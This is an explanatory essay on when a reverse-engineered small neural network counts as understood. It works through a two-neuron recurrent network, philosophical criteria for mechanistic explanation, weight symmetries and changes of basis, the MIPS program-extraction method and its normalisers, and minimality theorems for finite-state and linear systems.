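# When is a reverse-engineered small neural network understood?

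## What would it mean to explain how a small network does its task?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by factors called weights, adds up the results and passes on a number based on the sum. The weights start at random values, and a training procedure adjusts them in small steps until the network makes few errors on example inputs. The people who run the procedure can look at every weight afterwards, but often still cannot explain how the network gets its answers.

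Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain how a network does its task by studying its internals. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares this work to reverse engineering a compiled computer program. The weights are like the program's binary code, and the neurons' values during a run are like its memory. Large language models can have hundreds of billions of weights, so some researchers practise on networks with roughly ten to a few thousand. They train a network on a simple task, such as checking whether brackets balance, and then try to account for everything it does.

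*AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of small networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights each. ARC argues that nobody will fully understand a model with billions of weights until it is pretty easy to understand one with a few hundred. It suggests that so few people have tried to fully understand small networks partly because of "lingering philosophical confusion" over what an explanation is. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field does not yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description. It helps to begin with a network so small that every step of its computation fits on the page.

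### A network small enough to print

ARC trained one family of networks to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. When the list has only two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller one, and a network with two neurons and ten weights can do the job. It is a recurrent network, which means that it reads its input one number at a time and carries a short list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Here the hidden state h has two entries, one for each neuron, and starts at (0, 0). When the network reads the number x(t), it updates the hidden state by the rule

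h(t+1) = ReLU(Whh h(t) + Whi x(t))

The two weights in Whi carry the new number into the neurons, and the four weights in Whh carry the old hidden state into the new one. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. After the last input, four more weights, Woh, turn the hidden state into two scores called logits, one for each position in the list. The network's answer is the position with the larger logit. Training uses a formula called softmax to convert the logits into probabilities, and adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the correct position.

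After studying a trained network of this kind, ARC wrote down a set of weights by hand that gives the right answer for every pair of unequal numbers:

- Whi = (1, −1)
- Whh has the rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1)
- Woh has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1)

Two inputs, worked through to the answer, show the network running.

| Stage | Input (3, 1) | Input (−1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| First number times Whi | (3, −3) | (−1, 1) |
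| After ReLU: h(1) | (3, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Whh times h(1) | (−3, 3) | (1, −1) |
| Add second number times Whi | (−2, 2) | (3, −3) |
| After ReLU: h(2) | (0, 2) | (3, 0) |
| Logits: Woh times h(2) | (−2, 2) | (3, −3) |
| Answer | second position | first position |

Both answers are right, since 1 is smaller than 3 and −1 is smaller than 2. In general, the network subtracts one number from the other and answers according to the sign. After the first step, one neuron holds the first number if it is positive, and the other holds its absolute value if it is negative. This takes two neurons because ReLU sets negative values to zero, so a single neuron with a positive input weight would output zero for both −1 and −100. In the second step, Whh recombines these values, and adding the new number gives the differences x(1) − x(0) and x(0) − x(1). ReLU keeps whichever is positive. The output weights then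 produce a first logit of x(1) − x(0) and a second logit of x(0) − x(1), so the network picks the first position exactly when the first number is smaller.

### Task, function and steps

The question of how this network works could be about the task, the function the network computes, or the steps by which it computes that function. The task is what the trainers wanted the network to do, which is to return the position of the smaller number. The function is what the network returns for each input, including its mistakes. The hand-written network's function matches the task exactly, but the trained ten-weight network makes occasional mistakes, so "it finds the smaller number" is not quite true of it. When ARC tested the trained network on pairs of numbers drawn at random from a bell curve, it gave the wrong position for about 1 pair in 13,000. For some inputs, the trained weights multiply the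 two numbers by amounts that differ by about one part in 2,000, so the network can go wrong when the numbers are nearly equal.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) borrow a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished a computation's goal, the algorithm that achieves it, and the algorithm's physical implementation. Researchers already know essentially everything about a neural network's implementation, since they can read each weight and repeat each multiplication exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that this knowledge does not yet amount to understanding. For example, a reader has to do some algebra on the ten weights printed above to find the subtraction.

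Replacing a trained network with a tidy hand-written one raises the separate question of whether the two are still the same network. For now, we can treat the hand-written network as the thing to explain.

### Why matching the outputs is not enough

A lookup table of a network's answers, even an endless one, would not explain how the network arrives at them. For example, a table that gives the position of the smaller number in every pair of whole numbers from −10 to 10 has 441 rows and, apart from the 21 ties, agrees with the network on all of them. The table is as good as the network for anyone who only needs answers for those pairs, but it has no row for 11 or for one half.

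Philosophers of science call a model like this phenomenal, meaning that it reproduces a behaviour without describing what causes it. Craver (2006), in *When mechanistic models explain*, gives two examples. A Tinkertoy machine can play noughts and crosses without ever losing, but its gears do not explain how people play. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can be used to multiply numbers, though most people do not multiply that way.

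Replacing the table with a shorter description doesn't explain the network either. The one-line statement "the logits are the difference between the two numbers and its negative" is exactly right for every input, but it only summarizes the outputs. Craver's main example of such a description is the set of equations that the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 to predict the shape of the electrical pulse in a nerve cell. Hodgkin and Huxley insisted that the equations only described the pulse, and that equations of a very different form would probably have predicted it equally well. Craver also quotes the neuroscientist Michael Mauk, who later remarked that parts of the model could have been lookup tables.

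Craver wants more than this for a practical reason, which is that an explanation lets people work out what would happen if something about the system were different. If a fault held the network's second neuron at zero throughout, the steps described above imply that the network would still answer correctly when the second number is positive and larger than the first, and that the two logits would tie at zero in every other case. Nobody could derive this from the table or the one-line formula, because the second neuron appears in neither.

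### What philosophers ask of a mechanistic explanation

*Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) gives the best-known account of what the table lacks. It defines a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from some starting condition to some end condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a looser definition, which philosophers have since widely adopted. It keeps the parts, their activities and their organisation but does not require regularity. In the two-neuron network, the parts are neurons and weighted connections, the activities are multiplying, adding and setting negative values to zero, and the organisation is the wiring and the order of the steps.

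Machamer and colleagues also require that a complete description leave no gaps. In a mechanism that runs A → B → C, each arrow must stand for an activity that someone can specify. "The hidden state encodes the first number, and the network then compares it with the second" leaves a gap, because "compares" names a task without specifying how the network does it. Craver calls such words filler terms, and warns that they give an illusion of understanding once people forget that they are provisional. In this network, subtraction followed by ReLU fills the gap.

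An explanation can have no gaps and still describe a different system from the one it is meant to explain. Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, therefore add a mapping requirement, which Cao and Yamins (2021) quote in full in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*. The model's variables must correspond to identifiable components, activities or organisational features of the real mechanism, and the dependencies between variables must correspond to causal relations between those components.

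The two-neuron network never holds the larger of its two input numbers, so nothing in it corresponds to the central variable of a rival account, in which the network finds the larger number and then reports the other position. A program that worked this way would always be right. But the network ends in the same hidden state, (2, 0), for the pairs (1, 3) and (101, 103), although the larger number is 3 in one case and 103 in the other. The earlier hidden state depends only on the first number, so it can't hold the larger of the two either.

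Craver would call the rival a how-possibly model, which describes one way a system could produce the behaviour. A how-actually model describes the parts and activities that do produce it in the system being studied. A range of how-plausibly models, which fit what people know so far, falls between the two. The subtraction account is a how-actually model of this network because each quantity in the account is found in a particular neuron at a particular step.

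The mapping requirement may not be enough. In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, Franklin-Hall (2016) thinks that the philosophers of mechanism have left the hardest part undone. A person could describe a nerve cell as four large chunks of tissue, each changing the state of the next, or as an immense collection of atoms. Both descriptions can be true, and both mention organised parts that cause changes in one another, but a biologist would accept neither as an explanation. Franklin-Hall objects that the usual advice, to divide a system at its joints and describe it at the right level, doesn't include a way to find the joints.

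The same problem turns up even with two neurons. After the first step, one can describe the hidden state by the value of each neuron or, equally well, by the difference and the sum of the two values. The difference is the first number itself, and the sum is its absolute value. Only the difference affects the second step. Adding 5 to both neurons, so that (3, 0) becomes (8, 5), doesn't change the second step's result. A researcher who found the sum and concluded that the network uses the first number's absolute value would be wrong, even though the hidden state does contain it.

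In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make it a rule that showing information is present in a network does not show that the network uses it. They also distinguish showing that a part matters from showing what it does, and showing what each part does from showing how the parts depend on one another.

Researchers disagree about whether there is one right way to divide a network. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt it, and would judge a division by how well it supports prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each network has a single ideal explanation in terms of its own learned structure. The dispute matters little for a network with two neurons, since one line of algebra converts the neuron-by-neuron description into the other.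 Ross (2014) raises a more radical objection in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, arguing that a mathematical model of nerve cells explains without fitting the mechanists' framework at all. If Ross is right, the mapping requirement applies only to mechanistic explanations, but it is still the relevant test for anyone who wants to know the steps by which a particular network works.

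### The criteria that researchers use

Studies of small networks use narrower criteria, and they do not all choose the same ones. For example, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, want an interpretation to have parts that combine to explain the whole, to match the network's internal computation, and to be as short as those two requirements allow. Five criteria come up repeatedly.

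Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the network computes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish explanations that match only the network's outputs from those that also match its intermediate steps. Minimality means that nothing in the explanation could be removed. For example, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes finding a circuit as finding a minimal subset of the network's computation that is responsible for a behaviour. Uniqueness, or identifiability, means that only one explanation satisfies the researcher's chosen criteria. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the usual tests do not prove this. ARC prefers the standard of prediction from the weights, on which an explanation amounts to a mechanistic estimate, which is a figure for the network's performance that someone deduces from its structure without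 running it on samples. Legibility means that a person can inspect the explanation, name its parts and notice when they behave unexpectedly.

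## Is the simplified normal form still the same network?

The hand-written network is easy to follow partly because a person chose its 1s and −1s. Training almost never produces weights like these. Even a network that does its task perfectly usually has weights that look like random decimals, so researchers often tidy them before trying to explain the network. Some ways of tidying leave the output unchanged for every input, and others change it.

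### Why trained weights look random

Many settings of the weights compute the same function. Swapping the two neurons of the hand-written network, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every answer the same. Ten neurons can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways. Rescaling a neuron can also preserve the function. ReLU(2z) equals 2 ReLU(z), so doubling everything that flows into a neuron and halving everything that flows out of it doesn't change the answer.

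A symmetry of a network is a change to its weights that leaves its output the same on every input. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, catalogue the symmetries of common network components and trace much of the redundancy in modern networks to them. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, explain that trained weights look random because training starts from random weights and tends to stop at an arbitrary one of the equivalent settings. They group all the equivalent settings into one family and convert each network to a normal form, roughly the simplest member of its family, much as one reduces 6/8 to 3/4.

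### Changing the coordinates of a linear hidden state

The largest family belongs to networks whose hidden state is linear, meaning that no ReLU acts on it. Such a network follows the rules

h(t) = W h(t−1) + V x(t) + b

y(t) = G(U h(t) + c)

W, V and U correspond to Whh, Whi and Woh in the two-neuron network. The biases b and c are fixed numbers added at each step, and G stands for whatever the output part does next.

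Now take any square matrix A that has an inverse, and define a new hidden state h' = Ah. Multiplying the first rule by A, and replacing h with A⁻¹h' everywhere, gives

h'(t) = AWA⁻¹ h'(t−1) + AV x(t) + Ab

y(t) = G(UA⁻¹ h'(t) + c)

These rules have the same form as before, with new weights W' = AWA⁻¹, V' = AV and U' = UA⁻¹ and a new bias b' = Ab. This is a change of basis, and it leaves the output identical for inputs of any length. If the hidden state has n entries, the n² entries of A can take any values that keep A invertible. Transformers have a similar freedom. Zhao and colleagues show that an attention score depends on two weight matrices only through their product, so a change to one can cancel an invertible change to the other.

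### Why ReLU allows less

The two-neuron network applies ReLU to the hidden state itself, which rules out most changes of basis. A change of basis A works only if some matrix B satisfies ReLU(Az) = B ReLU(z) for every vector z. Three choices of z are enough to show how few matrices A meet this condition.

- Let z be −1 in one position and 0 elsewhere. Then ReLU(z) is zero, so ReLU(Az) must be zero as well, and the matching column of A has no negative entries.
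- Let every entry of z be positive. ReLU then changes nothing on either side, so Az = Bz, and B must equal A.
- Suppose that a row of A has two positive entries, p and q. Let z be 1 in p's position, −1 in q's position and 0 elsewhere. The left side gives ReLU(p − q) and the right side gives p, which is larger.

Each row of A therefore has exactly one positive entry and zeros elsewhere. Because A is invertible, the same is true of each column. So A can only reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number.

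In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) derive this result and its counterparts for other functions that networks use in place of ReLU. They also tested whether it makes individual neurons special. In an ordinary image classifier, single neurons were easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons. In two networks with no such function acting on the layer they tested, the mixtures were just as interpretable. This suggests that a neuron is a natural unit of explanation only where a function like ReLU acts on it.

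Reordering and positive rescaling are the only changes of basis that work for every setting of a ReLU layer's weights, but some settings have extra symmetries. For example, ReLU has no effect on a neuron whose sum never falls below zero, so such a neuron can absorb changes elsewhere in its layer. In *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) construct networks in which no pair of consecutive layers has extra symmetries but the whole network does. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) describes four ways in which extra symmetries can arise and proves that many networks have none.

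### Two mechanisms or one?

Suppose that the task is to output the sum of the last two inputs. A linear network with two hidden entries and no biases can do it with these weights:

- W has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0)
- V = (1, 0)
- U = (1, 1)

At each step, the new input goes into the first entry of the hidden state and the old first entry moves into the second, so the hidden state is a list of the last two inputs. U adds them. We can call this the list network.

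Now apply the matrix A with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), which replaces the first entry with the sum of both. The formulas above give

- W' with the rows (1, −1) and (1, −1)
- V' = (1, 0)
- U' = (1, 0)

This total network keeps the sum of the last two inputs in its first entry and the previous input in its second. At each step it subtracts the older input from the sum and adds the new one.

| Input | List network's hidden state | Total network's hidden state | Output of both |
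|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | 3 |
| 5 | (5, 3) | (8, 3) | 8 |
| 2 | (2, 5) | (7, 5) | 7 |

Described in words, these sound like two algorithms. One stores the inputs and adds them at the end, while the other keeps a running sum. They would also behave differently under a fault, and by Craver's standard this difference matters. If the second entry stayed at zero throughout, the list network would output 3, 5, 2, which is just the latest input each time. The total network would output 3, 8, 10, because it would never subtract anything.

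However, the two faults are different interventions. Setting the list network's second entry to zero turns (5, 3) into (5, 0). The matching change in the total network turns (8, 3) into (5, 0), which alters both entries. If an experimenter makes that change at every step, the total network also outputs 3, 5, 2. Every experiment on one network has an exact counterpart on the other.

The answer therefore depends on whether the separate entries count as parts. They would if each could fail independently. In a linear hidden state, though, no step of the computation treats one entry differently from a mixture of entries. The two forms therefore seem to be one mechanism described in two sets of coordinates. This limits how such a network can be explained, since "it keeps a running sum" is then true only in the coordinates that the researcher picked.

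Comparing hidden states directly does not settle such questions either. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, trained two-neuron ReLU networks to detect when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They measured how similar each network's hidden states were for every pair of inputs. They then added neurons that did not affect the output, such as ones with outgoing weights of zero. The similarity patterns of two networks could be nearly uncorrelated even when the networks computed exactly the same function, and highly correlated even when they computed different functions.

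Theiss and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, choosing the version with the smallest weights leaves only one pattern. The squared weights sum to 4 in the list network and 6 in the total network, so this rule would select the list network. That is a reason to prefer one description, but it does not show that the other is false.

### The five normalisers of MIPS

Michaud and colleagues use normal forms in MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), a method that turns a recurrent network into a short Python program. MIPS first searches for the smallest architecture that can do the task, then simplifies the trained network by applying five steps, called normalisers, in a fixed order. These networks can have ReLU units inside the update rule and the output part, but not on the hidden state itself, so every change of basis is exact.

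The first normaliser, whitening, collects the network's hidden states on its training data, then rescales and rotates them so that they vary equally in every direction. This change of basis does not alter the function the network computes. Its only purpose is to make the next calculation more stable.

Next, MIPS looks for a basis in which the entries of the hidden state affect one another as little as possible. Ideally W would become diagonal, so that each entry depended only on its own past. Some matrices don't allow this. For the list network, a diagonal W would have to be all zeros, which would leave the network with no memory. MIPS therefore uses the Jordan normal form, which also permits 1s just above the diagonal. This form gives both the list network and the total network a W with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0).

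Several changes of basis give the same Jordan form but different values in V. The Toeplitz normaliser, named after matrices whose entries are constant along each diagonal, picks one that makes V as simple as possible without changing W. In the example, V becomes (0, 1) and U becomes (1, 1). The list network and the total network then have identical weights, and the hidden state holds the previous input in its first entry and the latest in its second. The normal form fixes the basis by convention, because the faults and the hidden states did not determine it.

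Both steps are exact as changes of basis, but MIPS has to use approximations to find the basis. Jordan forms are unstable. Suppose W has the rows (0, 1) and (δ, 0). If δ is zero, nothing in the hidden state lasts more than two steps. Otherwise, the hidden state is multiplied by δ every two steps. MIPS chooses the basis as if δ were zero whenever its absolute value is below 0.7. The δ stays in the weights, so the function is unchanged, but anyone who relied on the Jordan form alone would miss the information that remains after two steps. When the update rule contains ReLU units, MIPS computes W as though they were absent. The change of basis is still exact, but there is less reason to expect it to simplify the real computation.

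De-biasing moves part of the bias b out of the hidden state and into the output. If W sends some direction of the hidden state to zero, a constant in that direction never reaches the next step, so MIPS can remove it from b and add its effect to c without changing the output. MIPS also does this for directions that W only shrinks to less than a tenth of their length, and then the change is approximate. For example, a hidden entry with a recurrent weight of 0.09 and a bias of 10 settles near 11 when it receives no input, but de-biasing would add the effect of a constant 10 to c.

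The last normaliser, quantization, rounds every weight and bias within 0.01 of a whole number to that number. Rounding isn't a symmetry, so even when every earlier step is exact, it replaces the network with a slightly different one.

### What rounding can hide

A rounding error of less than 0.01 does little harm in a weight that acts once, but a recurrent weight acts at every step, so its error compounds. Suppose a network stores a 1 in a hidden entry with a recurrent weight of 0.995, and the output part reads any value above one half as a 1. The stored value falls to about 0.90 after 20 steps, to just under one half after 139 and to 0.007 after 1,000. If MIPS rounds the weight to 1, the stored value stays at 1.

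The tasks in the MIPS benchmark use lists of 10 or 20 numbers. At those lengths, the trained and rounded networks would both give the right answer every time, so testing accuracy would not reveal the difference. The rounded network would do better on longer lists, but it would misdescribe the trained network, whose stored value decays. With a weight of 1.005, the stored value instead grows about 147-fold over 1,000 steps. Running both networks on lists far longer than those used in training would expose the error in either case.

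Rounding can still be reasonable, since a weight of 0.9999 may well be an imperfectly trained 1, and calling it 1 makes the algorithm easier to see. But the rounded version describes what the network approximates, so a faithful account would also give the input length at which the approximation fails.

### From hidden states to a program

After rounding the weights, MIPS makes the network discrete in a second way by extracting a finite-state machine, which has a fixed set of states and a table giving the next state for each combination of state and input. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) traces the technique to work by Giles and colleagues in 1991 and 1992. They grouped a recurrent network's hidden states into clusters and treated each cluster as one state of a machine.

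MIPS does the same and then looks for a pattern in the clusters. In a network trained to add binary numbers, about 10,000 hidden states fell into four tight clusters, which Michaud and colleagues interpret as the four possible values of two bits. A procedure called a Boolean autoencoder tries every way of matching clusters to pairs of bits and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. The number of possible assignments grows from 24 for two bits to 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four.

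When the hidden states encode whole numbers, they form a regular grid that is usually slanted and incomplete. MIPS uses an integer autoencoder to find the grid's spacing and starting point. In one dimension, for example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 differ by multiples of 1.5, so they are 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 and 5, with 0.2 added to each. MIPS can then replace the decimals with 1, 2, 4 and 5. In more dimensions, it applies the same idea to the volumes of grid cells.

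At this point the network is a set of lookup tables. The final step, symbolic regression, searches for short formulas that reproduce them. If a table is linear, MIPS fits the coefficients and rounds them to whole numbers. Otherwise it tries every formula of up to six symbols until one matches 100 data points.

The program for summing the last five inputs shows how much the normalisers matter. Both versions below keep five variables and read one number x at each step.

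| Quantity | Without normalisers | With normalisers |
|---|---|---|
| New a | 190 − b + c | x |
| New b | 480 + b − c − d − e + x | a |
| New c | 8 + b − e | b |
| New d | 472 − b + e − x | c |
| New e | a + b − e − 187 | d |
| Output | 483 − d | a + b + c + d + e |

The right-hand program shifts each input through five positions and outputs their sum. The left-hand program is equally correct. Both programs output 1 for five steps and then return to 0 when given a list of zeros with a single 1 in it. Since both are linear apart from the constants, they also agree on every other list. Liao (2024), in *Automated Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, says that the Jordan step simplifies the recurrent part, and that the Toeplitz and de-biasing steps reduce the number of places where x appears and the number of terms in the output.

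The later steps can also undo some of this simplification. For the sum of the last two inputs, MIPS produced a program that stores the running sum and 99 minus the latest input. These variables match neither the list network's coordinates nor the Jordan form's, because they come from the grid that MIPS fitted to the hidden states.

MIPS produced a program with perfect accuracy for 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had already discarded every task that their networks failed to learn, so the networks had learned the other 30 and the extraction failed. They describe two main causes. In some networks, noise and nonlinearity blur the grid, so a few entries in the lookup table are wrong and no short formula fits, as happened with the difference between the absolute values of two numbers. Other networks don't behave like finite-state machines. Those trained to report the most common number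 so far seem to store continuous quantities, and dividing these into separate states destroys the information.

### Does a verified program explain the network or replace it?

For binary addition, MIPS recovered the ripple-carry adder, the method children learn for adding columns of digits. The program starts from the right and reads one bit of each number at a time, along with a carry bit. It outputs 1 if an odd number of these three bits are 1, and sets the next carry to 1 if at least two are. To add 3 and 1, it reads the pairs (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0), and outputs 0, 0 and 1, which is 4 with its lowest bit first.

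Michaud and colleagues translated this program into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and added annotations by hand so that the checker could verify it. They say this shows that the adder works for any binary numbers, but the proof covers only numbers of exactly 10 bits. The proof is also about the program, so it doesn't rule out the trained network making a mistake on some rare pair. There are only 1,048,576 pairs of 10-bit numbers, so running the network on all of them would be a more direct check.

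A program can be correct without explaining the network. Michaud and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo examples of inputs and outputs from the same tasks, and it wrote correct programs for 30 of them, including 19 that MIPS also solved. GPT-4 Turbo's programs don't explain the recurrent networks, because it never had access to them. The MIPS programs have a better claim because their variables come from the networks' own hidden states. In the adder, for example, the carry bit corresponds to particular clusters, which is the kind of mapping that Kaplan and Craver require.

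To carry the proof over to the network, someone would have to prove that every hidden state in a cluster moves to the cluster named in the table, whatever the next input is. The adder has four clusters and four possible input pairs, so there are 16 cases, each covering a whole region of hidden states. If all 16 held, and the output part read every cluster correctly, the program and the network would agree on numbers of any length. According to *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, Casey proved in 1996 that any recurrent network that robustly learns a task suited to a finite-state machine must organise its hidden states to match that machine. This gives some theoretical reason for optimism, though a perfect test score is not enough to show that a network is robust.

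Whether the gap matters depends on what the program is for. The journal version of the MIPS paper, *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), proposes turning AI models into programs that people can formally verify. If the program replaces the network, the network's quirks no longer matter, and a rounding step that repairs a fading memory is an improvement. But someone who has to predict what the network will do needs an explanation that includes those quirks. The verified adder is a sound replacement for the network on 10-bit numbers, but as an explanation of the network it is well supported and still unproved.

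### Later work on extraction

Later work has extended extraction to harder cases. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) reads a finite-state machine off a recurrent network by treating each distinct hidden state as a state of the machine. If two input sequences lead to exactly the same hidden state, the network will respond identically to whatever inputs follow, so merging them loses nothing. That isn't guaranteed for hidden states that are only similar, because later inputs may drive them apart. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) handles very large or infinite sets of possible inputs, such as lists of decimals. It calls the extracted machine a surrogate model of the network, which is a more modest claim than calling it an explanation.

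Others change the network to make extraction easier. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* modifies both the architecture and the training, because the goal is to produce an accurate machine rather than to explain an ordinary network. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) do something similar for transformers in *Weights to Code*. In their Discrete Transformer, each attention unit learns to copy a single number from one position in the list, and each arithmetic unit usually takes only two numbers. Training gradually forces these choices to be all-or-nothing. A search for formulas then turns the units into Python.

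In a comparison on 24 tasks with whole-number answers, the Discrete Transformer produced perfect programs for 20 and MIPS for 21. Both methods failed at binary division by 3 and at simulating a particle in a magnetic field. The Discrete Transformer also produced accurate programs for five tasks with continuous quantities, such as a moving average, where MIPS does not apply. This is real progress on the second cause of failure, but Zhang and colleagues built these networks to be explainable. Even for such networks, the simplified result can omit parts of the original program. The raw program for the sum of the last two inputs has two attention units that both fetch the previous input, with weights of about 1 and 0.01. The simplified formula, y(t) = x(t) + x(t−1), omits the second unit.

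Zhang and colleagues also steered training towards different programs for simulating a spring. The usual solution was y(t) = y(t−1) − y(t−2) + x(t). When they hid the two most recent outputs, the network learned y(t) = −y(t−3) + x(t) + x(t−1). Substituting the first formula into itself gives the second, so they describe the same motion. But running the first step by step requires storing two numbers, while the second requires four. No invertible matrix connects hidden states of different sizes, so these two solutions differ in a way that the list and total networks do not.

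*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) searches for code that approximates individual attention heads in language models, then runs the model with the code in place of the heads. For a substantial fraction of the attention patterns, this did not change the model's behaviour much. Replacing part of a network is a stricter test than comparing final answers, because the remaining trained parts have to be able to use the program's output. A program that replaces a whole network, as the MIPS adder does, is not tested in this way.

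## Does it help to study the smallest network that does the task?

MIPS starts from the smallest architecture it can find because a smaller network leaves less to explain. Minimality may also rule out other solutions of the same size, if only one network that small can do the task. Both advantages depend on how size is measured.

### Four ways to count

A researcher can measure size by the number of neurons or hidden-state entries, the number of connections with nonzero weights, the number of states in a finite-state machine, or the length of a program. The smallest network by one of these measures can be larger than necessary by another.

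One example task is to read a list of bits and report, at each step, whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1. The obvious network stores the latest bit a and the previous bit b in two hidden entries, and outputs ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a). It needs eight nonzero weights.

A single hidden entry can also do the task if it follows the rule h(t) = h(t−1)/3 + x(t). The latest bit then contributes 1 or 0 to h, the previous bit contributes 1/3 or 0, and all the older bits together contribute at most 1/6. Each of the four possible pairs of latest and previous bits therefore puts h in a separate range.

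| Latest bit | Previous bit | Range of h | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 1/6 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/3 to 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 to 7/6 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 4/3 to 3/2 | 0 |

Four ReLU neurons can turn h into the right output:

y = 6 [ReLU(h − 1/6) − ReLU(h − 1/3) − ReLU(h − 7/6) + ReLU(h − 4/3)]

This version has half as many hidden entries, but it has more neurons in total and 14 nonzero weights and biases. Both networks behave like a machine with four abstract states, one for each combination of the latest bit and the current output. These states are easy to see in the two-entry network because its hidden state takes only four values. In the one-entry network, the hidden state can take 1,024 different values after ten bits, and someone would have to notice that they fall into four groups.

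Program length can also conflict with other measures of size, such as the number of states or hidden entries. A running total takes one line of code but needs a separate state for every value the total can reach. For bitwise AND, which reports whether two bits are both 1, Michaud and colleagues found a network with a single hidden entry. The program MIPS extracted from it has two variables and a six-clause formula, although "c and d" would have been enough.

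### When the smallest description is unique

In the late 1950s, John Myhill and Anil Nerode showed what the smallest deterministic finite-state machine for a task must look like. Two input histories are equivalent if they give the same output now and the same outputs later, whatever inputs follow. The smallest machine has one state for each class of equivalent histories, because a machine that used the same state for histories from different classes would get some output wrong. Any other machine of that size that does the task is the same machine with its states renamed.

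The theorem requires a finite set of input symbols, a finite number of classes, and a correct output for lists of every length. Binary addition from the lowest bit upwards meets these conditions. The possible input histories fall into four classes, one for each combination of the carry and the bit just written, and the trained adder's hidden states form four clusters. Any deterministic machine that adds in this order has to keep track of the carry, so any correct explanation of the adder must include it.

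The result is weaker for lists of a fixed length. No later inputs can distinguish a state that arises only at the last step from other states with the same output, so there may be several smallest machines. The result also doesn't apply to a network that reads arbitrary decimals, such as the two-neuron network that finds the smaller number, because each possible first number needs its own state and no finite machine has enough.

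Rudolf Kalman proved a counterpart for linear systems in the 1960s. It covers networks whose update rule and output are both linear and whose hidden state starts at zero. Such a network has the fewest possible hidden entries exactly when the inputs can move the hidden state in every direction and every direction eventually affects the output. Any two minimal networks that compute the same function differ only by a change of basis. The list network and the total network are one such pair.

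One can calculate the smallest possible number of hidden entries in advance. When the system receives a 1 followed by zeros, it produces outputs m(0), m(1), m(2) and so on. The minimum is the rank, or number of independent rows, of the matrix with m(i + j) in row i and column j, counting from zero. For a network that recalls the input from two steps back, the outputs are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and so on. The nonzero part of the matrix has the rows (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0), so the rank is 3.

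In general, a linear network needs k + 1 entries to recall the input from k steps back, and k entries to sum the last k inputs. The MIPS search arrived at these numbers for every recall and sum task in its benchmark, so it found the minimum for a linear network on those tasks. The same theorem explains how the two spring formulas that the Discrete Transformer learned are related. The version that stores four numbers contains redundant directions, and removing them leaves the two-number version, up to a change of basis.

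Kalman's theorem applies to the function a trained network computes, which may differ slightly from the intended one. The theorem also leaves the choice of basis open, so minimality alone does not determine what each hidden entry stands for.

Héctor Sussmann's *Uniqueness of the Weights for Minimal Feedforward Nets with a Given Input-Output Map* (1992) goes further, down to individual neurons. It covers networks with a single linear output and one hidden layer, whose neurons apply tanh, a function that maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. If two such networks give the same output for every real-valued input, and no smaller one does, they can differ only in the order of their hidden neurons and in sign flips. A flip reverses the sign of a neuron's bias and of every weight into and out of it, which leaves the network's output unchanged because tanh(−z) equals −tanh(z). A network with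 ten hidden neurons therefore has about 3.7 billion equivalent versions, but each neuron plays the same role in all of them, apart from its sign.

Few of the networks in these case studies meet Sussmann's conditions. ReLU neurons can also be rescaled without changing the network's output, and they sometimes have further symmetries. The theorem does not cover recurrent networks or transformers. Minimality therefore constrains abstract states most tightly, linear hidden states less tightly, and neurons usually not at all.

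### How MIPS searches for a small network

Michaud and colleagues describe each architecture by five numbers. In order of importance, these are the depth of the output part, the depth of the update rule, the number of hidden entries, the width of the output part and the width of the update rule. If two architectures have the same depths, the one with fewer hidden entries therefore ranks ahead of the one with a narrower output part, however large the difference in width.

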